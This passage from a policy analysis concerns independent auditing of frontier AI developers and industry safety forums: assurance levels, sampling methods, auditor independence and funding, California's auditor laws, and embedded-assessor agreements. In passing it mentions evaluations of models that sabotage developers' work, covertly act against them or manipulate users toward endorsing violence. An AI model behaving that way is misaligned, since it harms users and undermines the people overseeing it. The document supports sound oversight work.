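| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, decisions as the company makes them | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
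| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, facilities at short notice, with several independent audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. An AAL-1 auditor would test Company A's model and might well discover that it is good at hacking, but would probably accept the company's statement that it had run its own tests. An AAL-2 auditor would try to reproduce a sample of those tests and find that none existed. An AAL-3 auditor would have been following the release decision as the company made it.

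A high level does not mean a good result. After years inside a company, an auditor could conclude, at AAL-3, that its safeguards are terrible. If a company advertises that it has "achieved AAL-2", readers still need to know what the auditor concluded.

### Current practice and the path to higher levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model would undermine its developer's work) among the first audits at that level. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as customers, and those with early access rarely had it for more than a few weeks before a release.

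They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their intellectual property. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant early investment, and they called both dates uncertain.

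The date for AAL-2 has passed. A company that claims an AAL-2 audit should be able to show that the auditors worked for months, examined samples of its logs and reproduced some of its tests. If the auditors had only three weeks and remote access, the audit was AAL-1 at best.

The hardest part of reaching the higher levels is confirming that the company has disclosed everything relevant. An auditor can check every document the company provides and still miss a model that the company never mentioned. One remedy is to account for the company's computing power and ask the company to explain any gaps in the records, because a large training run uses a lot of computing power. Another is to pay rewards to employees who report that the company hid something.

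Auditors also need to know when their findings are out of date, and companies need to protect their secrets from auditors who see nearly everything. Cryptography may eventually help with both. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove that a statement about its system is true without revealing anything else about the system. But such methods are not yet efficient enough for practical use at scale. A trial of confidential testing involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

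Simpler methods are available now. Auditors can work inside a company with roughly the access of its employees, as American regulators do at the most important banks and at nuclear power plants. Dario Amodei proposed a similar arrangement in September, with outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to try this in AAL-3 pilots without waiting for the cryptography, and to publish what works and what fails. They also propose accrediting auditors, creating a body to inspect them, and requiring audits when governments buy AI for uses such as health and defence.

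### The Forum's own account of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways its member firms use outsiders, which the Forum calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's tests. They might rerun some, ideally those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. They might examine whether a test measures the right thing, such as whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to carry out real attacks or only the ability to solve puzzles. Or they might check the reasoning used to decide from the results that the model can be released. The Forum lists common errors in such reasoning, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

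In robustness work, outsiders test the model with their own methods or try to break its safeguards as an attacker would. In supplementation, they provide expertise the developer lacks, for example by designing a biology test. This can improve the developer's testing, but it doesn't verify anything, because the outsider is helping to do the work that somebody else should check. A company that says it "worked with third-party experts" should specify which of these the experts did.

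The Forum's report is good on technique. Its section on rerunning tests plainly describes the difficulties, such as obtaining a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. An AAL-2 auditor who has to reproduce a company's tests would find it useful.

The Forum differs from Brundage and colleagues mainly over who controls the assessment. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what the developers expect to be most informative, and assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when they find something worrying. The Forum also accepts open-ended assessments by a developer's own employees if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues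 do not consider internal auditors independent enough to give credible assurance on their own.

The Forum excluded broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its report, so it would be unfair to fault the report for not offering a full audit. But a company could follow every recommendation in the report without anyone checking whether it kept its model weights secure or obeyed its own release rules.

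The Forum also planned a follow-up publication that would relate its three uses to established terms and standards for testing. Its publications page listed no such publication in September 2026. The Forum set no date, so it has not broken a promise, but a checker should add the planned publication to the list.

### Applying the designs to a forum

None of these three documents proposes an audit of an industry safety forum. One may exist elsewhere, but the leading work on AI auditing is about developers, so the design below adapts that work.

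Auditing a forum is easier than auditing a developer because there is no model to test. The evidence is mostly documents, and a forum the size of the Frontier Model Forum should not have many. The auditor would read them in confidence and publish only counts and conclusions.

| Record | What the auditor would check | What the auditor could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | Whether the board decided to drop a public promise, and why | The date of the decision and whether the board recorded a reason |
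| Admission files | Whether each member gave evidence on every criterion, and whether anyone assessed it | The number of complete files, and of applications refused |
| Grant decisions | Scores, reviewers' conflicts of interest, and any intervention by a member company | Total paid, and the number of awards that went against the scores |
| Log of shared information | Whether the forum recorded each item correctly and sent it to the right members | Items by category, the error rate, and how many items led to a reported change in safeguards |

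For the Frontier Model Forum, these records could settle questions that public evidence could not. The minutes might show what happened to the advisory board. The grant records would show whether the Forum allocated more than $10 million and whether member companies influenced the second round. The admission files would show whether the four founders ever had to meet the criteria they helped write.

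There are six members and 23 listed grants, so the auditor can read every admission file and grant decision. Only the log is likely to be long enough to need sampling.

Anonymity is difficult when a body has few members. If the auditor reports that one of six admission files is incomplete, journalists will try to guess whose it is. The auditor could give that member a month to supply the missing evidence and then publish both the original count and the corrected one. A further delay to protect the member's reputation would be hard to justify, since an incomplete file contains no dangerous information.

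A forum's auditor should state how much they took on trust, which is the idea behind the assurance levels. "We read the minutes that the forum's staff selected" and "we read all the minutes and interviewed two directors" support different conclusions. The levels do not fit a forum well, because Brundage and colleagues define them by access to models, training data and computing records.

Their cost estimates don't fit well either. An AAL-1 audit of a developer would cost between a tenth and a fifth of the Frontier Model Forum's reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year. An audit of a few hundred documents should cost much less. The Forum had nearly $1 million left over in its first year.

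This kind of audit would still reveal little about what members do. The auditor can confirm that a company's admission file describes a process for delaying dangerous releases, but not that the company uses it. Likewise, if three members told the forum that they had strengthened their safeguards after a warning, the auditor can confirm only that they said so.

### Sampling the log

Suppose a forum's log contains 200 entries, of which 10 were mishandled. Before looking at any entries, the auditor should write down what counts as mishandling, such as putting an item in the wrong category, failing to send it to a member that needed it, or letting a member use it for a purpose the sharing agreement does not allow. The auditor then draws 30 entries at random.

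The easiest way to find the chance of catching a problem is to work out the chance of missing all ten mishandled entries. The sample leaves out 170 of the 200 entries, so any one mishandled entry has a 170 in 200 chance of being among those the auditor doesn't read. If it is, 169 unread places remain among the other 199 entries, so the chance for the next is 169 in 199. This continues until the tenth:

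170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.189

The auditor therefore has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. That is quite good for reading 15% of the log, but it depends on the log being complete and the auditor choosing the sample.

| Situation | Chance of finding at least one mishandled entry |
|---|---|
| The auditor draws 30 at random from the full log | 81% |
| The auditor draws 51 at random from the full log | 95% |
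| The auditor draws 30 but recognises only half of the mishandled entries they read | 55% |
| The forum left five of the ten out of the log, and the auditor draws 30 | 57% |
| The forum left all ten out of the log | 0% |
| The forum picks the 30 entries and avoids the ten | 0% |

A clean result means very little if the forum picks the sample, because even honest staff may choose the entries with the tidiest paperwork. The forum should instead give the auditor a numbered list of all its entries, and the auditor should then draw numbers at random to decide which ones to read.

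Missing entries are a worse problem because sampling more of the log won't reveal them. An auditor who reads all 190 remaining entries will still find nothing wrong if the forum left out the ten that matter. The solution is to start from records that the forum doesn't control. Every message has a sender and at least one recipient, so the auditor can ask the member companies for their own records, draw a sample, and check whether each sampled message appears in the log. If the companies have records of 200 messages and ten are missing from the log, a random sample of 30 has the same 81% chance of including at least one of the missing messages.

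This check fails if the sender and every recipient also hide the message. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers at companies, and a forum's auditor could offer the same to staff at the forum and its members. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A warning that a company should have sent but didn't would not appear in the log or the members' messages, so only a review of that company could find it.

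Readers can easily overestimate what a sample with no errors shows. If 18 of the 200 entries were mishandled, a random sample of 30 would still miss all of them almost 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 30 entries can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 18 entries, or 9% of the log, were mishandled. The auditor can accurately publish "We found no errors in 30 of 200 entries", but the sample is too small to support the claim that "the log is accurate".

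Random sampling is also likely to miss rare but serious failures. If the forum badly mishandled a single urgent warning, a sample of 30 has only a 15% chance of including it. The auditor should read every entry that the forum or a member marked as serious, then sample the rest.

### Three objections

Critics of auditing worry that it becomes a formality, in which auditors work through a checklist and companies learn which items matter. Inspectors of American financial auditors have repeatedly criticised them for following procedures so mechanically that they risk missing larger problems. A forum's auditor could do the same by confirming only that a log exists and that its category column is filled in.

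Brundage and colleagues reply that an audit's goals should stay fixed while its methods change, and that auditors must be free to follow up anything that looks odd. They also want an oversight body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their credentials. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would quickly expose careless work. This is reasonable, but much of it depends on a body that governments may take years to create. Until then, a forum could ask its auditor to publish the method and questions in advance, so that outsiders can object if the audit is too easy to pass.

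Another objection is that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is a lack of technical standards for testing frontier models, and that this makes assessors' results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues agree that detailed, widely accepted criteria do not yet exist. However, a group of evaluators has published a first standard for how outside evaluations should work.

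Compliance reviews largely avoid this objection because they judge a company against its own promises. A reviewer does not need an international agreement on hacking tests to check whether Company A ran the ones it promised. A forum's auditor can likewise use the forum's charter, admission criteria and information-sharing agreement as the standard. The objection is still serious for anyone who wants to know whether those promises are good enough, and an auditor who gives an opinion on that should say that it is partly a personal judgement.

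The last objection is that AI systems change faster than anyone can review them. A company can alter a model's filters the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine a company's governance once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be before an old finding stops being valid, so a company and its auditor could disagree about whether a new version needs another review.

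Speed is much less of a problem for a forum, because its charter, membership and grants change slowly enough for an annual audit. The log could be an exception in an emergency, when members might exchange dozens of warnings in a week. The auditor should then review those entries within a month or two, while the senders still remember what they did.

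## Choose and pay reviewers so that they stay independent

A company that hires its own reviewer can also decline to hire that reviewer again. Suppose Company A pays an audit firm $500,000 for a compliance review, and the firm reports that the company skipped its hacking tests. Company A runs the tests, then gives next year's contract to a competitor known for less critical reports. Nobody has lied or offered a bribe, but every firm in the market now knows that a critical report can lose it a client.

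Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Auditors also have a reason to protect their reputation, because a clean report means little from a firm that passes everyone. But the people who read the report do not award the contract. The best experimental evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from factories in India.

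### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

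The system already had safeguards like those people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that disclosed their audit fee paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably reported readings they hadn't taken.

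The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

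Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many false readings were just under the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two sets, so the problem was not confined to a few dishonest firms.

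Average pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell, and about six months after the last audits it was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from accurate readings, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. Under the new rules, about 70% of plants submitted an audit each year, much as before.

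Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. An AI company that adopts only the cheapest part of the package therefore can't cite the Gujarat experiment as proof that this part works on its own.

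### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but AI auditors face the same incentive they studied, and it may be stronger. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants and survive the loss of one, but an evaluator with three frontier developers as clients would lose much of its income if one left.

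Random assignment is harder in AI because few organisations can do the work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while an AI company might have three qualified candidates for a review of its biological safeguards. A random draw among three would still take the choice away from the company.

The biggest difference is that a second team can test the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later, and a large gap between the two readings needs explaining. Most judgements about AI safety can't be checked this way. Two competent, honest reviewers can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. Even test scores can shift with the conditions. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that models responded somewhat differently when the researchers changed the user's apparent identity,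 though the effects were small on average.

A second team can still check some audit findings, as in Gujarat. It can confirm whether a log contains a test run, whether the same version of a model gets a similar score when retested, and whether managers approved a release before or after they received the test report.

The repeat audits that an oversight body might commission could also test judgements, if the second reviewer did not see the first reviewer's conclusions. One disagreement would show very little, but a pattern across many could reveal bias. If disagreements are honest and second reviewers are not stricter by temperament, the first reviewer's judgement should be the more favourable to the client about half the time. If it were more favourable in nine out of ten disagreements, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 1% of the time. Four out of four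 would happen by chance one time in 16, which is too often to justify accusing anyone. The method needs a lot of audits, and there are not many yet.

Another approach is to plant errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For an AI audit, an oversight body could plant ten errors in a company's files, such as a missing approval or an altered score. If the auditor finds eight of them and also finds 12 real errors, the files probably contained about 15 real errors (12 ÷ 0.8). That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful if somebody at the company tried to hide the real ones. A few trusted employees would have to help plant the errors, and they could warn the auditor. Still, this would test an auditor's skill and honesty without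 requiring anyone to know the correct answer to a hard safety question.

The effect on pollution is the finding least certain to carry over to AI safety bodies. The plants probably cut their pollution because a regulator that could impose real penalties was going to read the reports. An honest audit of a voluntary commitment might show that a body had broken it without leading to any change.

### Who could pay

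Anthropic pays one of its reviewers directly. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company for a period as embedded assessors, testing its safeguards and assessing whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying them itself because the work was important and urgent, but thought that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

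Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour among other things, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation. It generally asks clients for a market rate until better mechanisms exist. METR takes the opposite view and accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

| Payer | Who favours it | Main weakness |
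|---|---|---|
| The company under review | Apollo Research, for now | A critical report can cost the reviewer its next contract |
| A pool that several companies pay into | Anthropic, in the long term | The companies may together prefer lenient reviewers |
| Donors | METR | Donors can leave, and some may have a stake in AI companies |
| Government | Anthropic, in the long term | Budgets and political priorities change |
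| Insurers | Presumably firms that sell AI insurance | An insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover |

The pool in Gujarat worked under the researchers' control, and the plants had no say in who received the money. A pool managed by AI companies would be much weaker. The AI Safety Fund is a warning, since outsiders cannot tell how much say the companies have in its awards. A better pool would set each company's contribution by a formula, such as a share of revenue, and have someone outside the companies choose the reviewers. The law would also have to require these payments, or a company could stop paying after a bad report.

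Funding from donors lets evaluators work without a developer's permission. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, describes a test by the non-profit FAR.AI in which Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from a funder that wants others to support the work, but the case is a good example of what an evaluator can do without a contract.

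Public authorities sometimes rely on expertise that private donors pay for. Founders Pledge also reports that the European Union's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, so non-profits have helped with support from donors. The grants include $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop evaluations for the Office's consortium on manipulation.

Insurers have a good incentive to want accurate audits, since an insurer that believes a flattering one may later have to pay for an accident. But an insurer could respond to bad findings by charging more for cover, and it has little reason to publish them. It also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster that is already large enough to bankrupt it becomes ten times larger.

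### How the evaluators are funded

METR's *Updates* page reported in August 2026 that the organisation had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but commitments can cover several years, so METR's income has not necessarily grown fivefold. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR from a group of donors. This is more than the total contributions METR reported for that year, so some of the money was probably for later years.

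Most of METR's income comes from individuals and foundations. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it took no payment from OpenAI.

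METR has also tightened its rule on gifts from developers' employees. Barnes once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept donations from employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The old limit was loose for an organisation that values its independence, and the new rule is easier for outsiders to understand.

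Apollo Research also began with donors' money, including a grant of $2,178,700 (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research general support*). It now charges for evaluations but refuses contracts in which payment depends on the result. It also bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest, and refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

The last rule may leave a gap for indirect funding. Apollo received a grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round in November 2025, the month it published the policy. The grant does not obviously break the rule, because the fund is not a company whose models Apollo tests, but frontier developers pay for the forum that runs the fund. A stricter rule would cover money that reaches an evaluator through an intermediary.

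In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. If a developer buys Apollo's monitoring tool, Apollo should not judge whether that developer monitors its agents well. The rules Apollo published in November do not mention product sales, but they describe only part of its internal policy.

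Transluce is a non-profit that raises donations and builds tools for monitoring and testing AI systems. Developers have used its tools to align frontier models such as Claude 4, and governments have used them too. Its non-profit status does not show whether any of these users pay. Even if none do, it would be awkward for Transluce to assess a model that its own tools had helped to improve.

Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will eventually expect a return, which gives it a reason to keep large customers happy. Accenture, by contrast, is big enough to survive without Anthropic's contract. But a consultancy of that size may also advise other businesses on which AI models to buy or help install them,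 so an outsider should ask about all its dealings with a developer, beyond the evaluation fee.

### Ties other than money

A developer can punish an evaluator by withdrawing access, even if it pays the evaluator nothing. METR's *Featured Research* page listed 22 risk assessments by late September 2026 and marked 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone could download. METR needs developers' cooperation to assess closed models, however much its donors give. Barnes acknowledged this when she listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. Several companies also gave METR free access for general research, and they could withdraw it without breaking any agreement about evaluations.

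Evaluators and developers also compete for the same employees. Barnes explained that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. People who know those details often learned them at a developer. They may still have friends there, own shares that would lose value after a damaging report, or hope to go back for a higher salary.

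It makes more sense to keep reviewers from assessing their former employer for a year or two, and to require them to sell their shares or step aside, than to ban evaluators from hiring former employees of AI companies. A ban would protect independence but leave evaluators short of expertise. Job offers need a similar rule, because a reviewer who hopes to join a company may be careful about what they write.

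Friendships between assessors and company staff are harder to regulate. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded assessors get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Moving assessors to another company after a fixed period would help, but they would leave just as they have learned how the company works. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, so rotation is probably useful only alongside other measures.

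Donors can also connect an evaluator to a developer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, claims that Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic and observes its board, is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. It also says that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating method. A checker should confirm these claims with SaferAI before relying on them. The article acknowledges that SaferAI has downgraded companies, which suggests that its ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that readers should still know about the connection. They should, because otherwise they can't take the conflict into account when they read the ratings.

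Several evaluators can also share one donor. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded Apollo. It is also a major supporter of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI trends, and gave it more than $22 million in October 2026. Such a donor might never interfere with anyone's findings, but if its priorities changed, several supposedly separate evaluators could have to shrink in the same year. For the same reason, two favourable reports from organisations with the same main donor are slightly weaker evidence than two from organisations with nothing in common.

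### A reviewer for a forum

These arrangements are all for reviewing companies, and an industry safety forum needs its own. The Frontier Model Forum's members already pool their dues, so no single company would pay for the audit. But its board is made up of the members' employees, so if the board chose the auditor, the six companies would together be choosing their own reviewer.

The Forum could borrow much of the Gujarat design at little cost. It could publish a list of firms that meet stated conditions and let an outside body, such as a university, draw one at random to serve as auditor for three years. It could then deposit all three years' fees with a third party, so that it could not cancel the contract over an unwelcome finding. A second firm could recheck a random fifth of the auditor's findings. Most of these would be about minutes, grants and logs, so they would be much easier to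 recheck than a judgement about a model.

The organisations that know most about frontier AI are poorly suited to this job. METR needs the members' cooperation for most of its work, and Apollo should not audit a fund that gave it a grant. An accounting firm would be more suitable because most of the evidence is documents. But large accounting firms may also work for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the Forum should require candidates to disclose their income from each member before the draw.

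### Who may call themselves an auditor

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Evaluators have sometimes been more careful about calling their work auditing. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal auditing arrangements.

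Accreditation would give buyers and readers a common minimum standard for reviewers. An accrediting body would probably examine an applicant's staff, methods, record-keeping, security and handling of conflicts of interest, and could also inspect finished work. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, defined criteria, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent quality review. She would also question the objectivity of a firm that had helped design the safeguards it was assessing.

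Desai has a commercial interest in this argument because, as the article discloses, she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. If governments or customers required accreditation, Schellman would gain business and some of its competitors might have to leave the market. Her proposals are still mostly sensible, and she accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. The danger is that accreditors will favour the paperwork that established firms already do well. A small non-profit might lack a quality manual even if it were the best in the world at finding deceptive behaviour in a model.

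Certificates can also cover less than their names suggest. In November 2025 Apollo was working towards certification under several security and management standards. Those certificates would help show that it protects clients' secrets, but not that it can find a dangerous model.

Reviewers' skill is difficult to certify because frontier AI is so broad. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they do not understand. Few organisations could meet that standard when auditing a whole company. It would be more realistic to accredit firms by subject, so that one could qualify to review biological safeguards and another to review computer security. An accreditor could test applicants by checking whether they find planted errors.

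### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates an official designation for expert organisations, and AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts certain audits to register. According to CNBC, Anthropic and OpenAI supported both.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted law, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO). The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest, and reach conclusions free from the control of the company they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, considering problems such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. GovBuddy's summary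 above the text still describes a state commission from an earlier draft.

SB 813 lets the company under review pay the IVO, but the fee must be at a reasonable market rate and cannot depend on the result. This would forbid the practice in Gujarat, where the price of an audit could depend on what the report contained. As with Apollo's similar rule, though, the company could still hire a more lenient IVO the next year.

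The law does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. An audit could help a company somewhat in court, where it would be relevant to a claim for harm but not conclusive. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom introduced the idea of IVOs in June 2025, so its chief executive comments on them as an advocate as well as an expert.

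AB 1405 is stricter in some ways. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Registered auditors must display their number in advertisements and give each client a signed statement that they followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

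The law also bars auditors from taking on a covered audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not seek or negotiate a job with a client while working on its audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators dropped both fixed periods, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job with a client as soon as its audit ends.

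Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements, presumably because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The digest describes no test of skill for other auditors. A registration number is therefore a sign that an auditor has accepted certain duties, but readers need other evidence that the auditor is competent. Even a register may be expensive to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

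Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 is likely to cover the audit of a forum. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls for an AI system or model that are needed to comply with state law. A review of the Frontier Model Forum's minutes and grants would not fit that definition, and a review of a company's purely voluntary commitments might not either. AB 1405 has its own definition, which anyone planning such a review should check before 2029.

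### What evaluators should disclose

Evaluators ask companies to be open, so they should expect to be asked the same. METR sorts information, including its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels from public to highly restricted (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Some secrecy about unreleased models is unavoidable, but an evaluator should have to give a specific reason for keeping a funder or a relationship with a developer secret.

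Related organisations already offer better models of financial disclosure. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more with the donor, month and amount, while METR's public list of supporters names many donors but gives no amounts. On its *Financial Transparency* page, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, estimated that its free access to OpenAI's products was worth $120,000. Evaluators could value their own free access in the same way, so that readers could compare it with the evaluators' income.

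Evaluators should also publish their conflict-of-interest policies and report their own security failures, since they hold other people's secrets. In August 2026, for example, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

General policies are not enough for a reader who wants to know how far to trust one report. METR promises to disclose any conflict it could not remove in the report concerned, which is the right place for it. For a paid review of Company B, an evaluator's statement might read:

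"Company B chose us from three bidders and paid us $400,000, a fifth of our income this year. It also gave us model access worth about $90,000. One of our five reviewers worked there until March 2025 and has since sold her shares. We have sold the company no other services. We began two earlier reviews of Company B but did not publish them."

Most of this would reassure a careful reader, or at least help them judge how much to discount the findings. But the last sentence would leave them wondering what happened to the other two reviews.

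## Agree what reviewers may see and publish

Company B's reviewers began two reviews that they never published. They may have found nothing worth reporting, or their contract may have let the company stop them. Even the most independent reviewers can only find problems in what a company shows them and can only publish what their contract allows, so the terms of a review are worth reading before its findings.

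The terms should settle which systems and documents the reviewers may see, which staff they may interview, how long they have, who chooses the questions, what the company may redact, and who makes the final decision on publication. One bad term can undermine the others, however good they are. Reviewers with access to every log will still miss most of the contents if they have only three days, and even a year on site helps only the company if they have no right to publish.

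The best examples of such terms are in the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with evaluators in the autumn of 2026, but these cover reviews of companies. No industry safety forum appears to have published terms for a review of itself.

### The pledges and the agreements

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier companies admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to do so, promising "employee-like access". According to an opinion article in the Financial Express, Amodei also argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI called for editorial independence.

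On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main terms from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. METR's part concerns a run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. "Alignment" means a model behaves as its developers intend.

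| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with any redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
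| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved staff | Findings, but none about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

A month earlier, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The evaluators see safety material that the company considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and they publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

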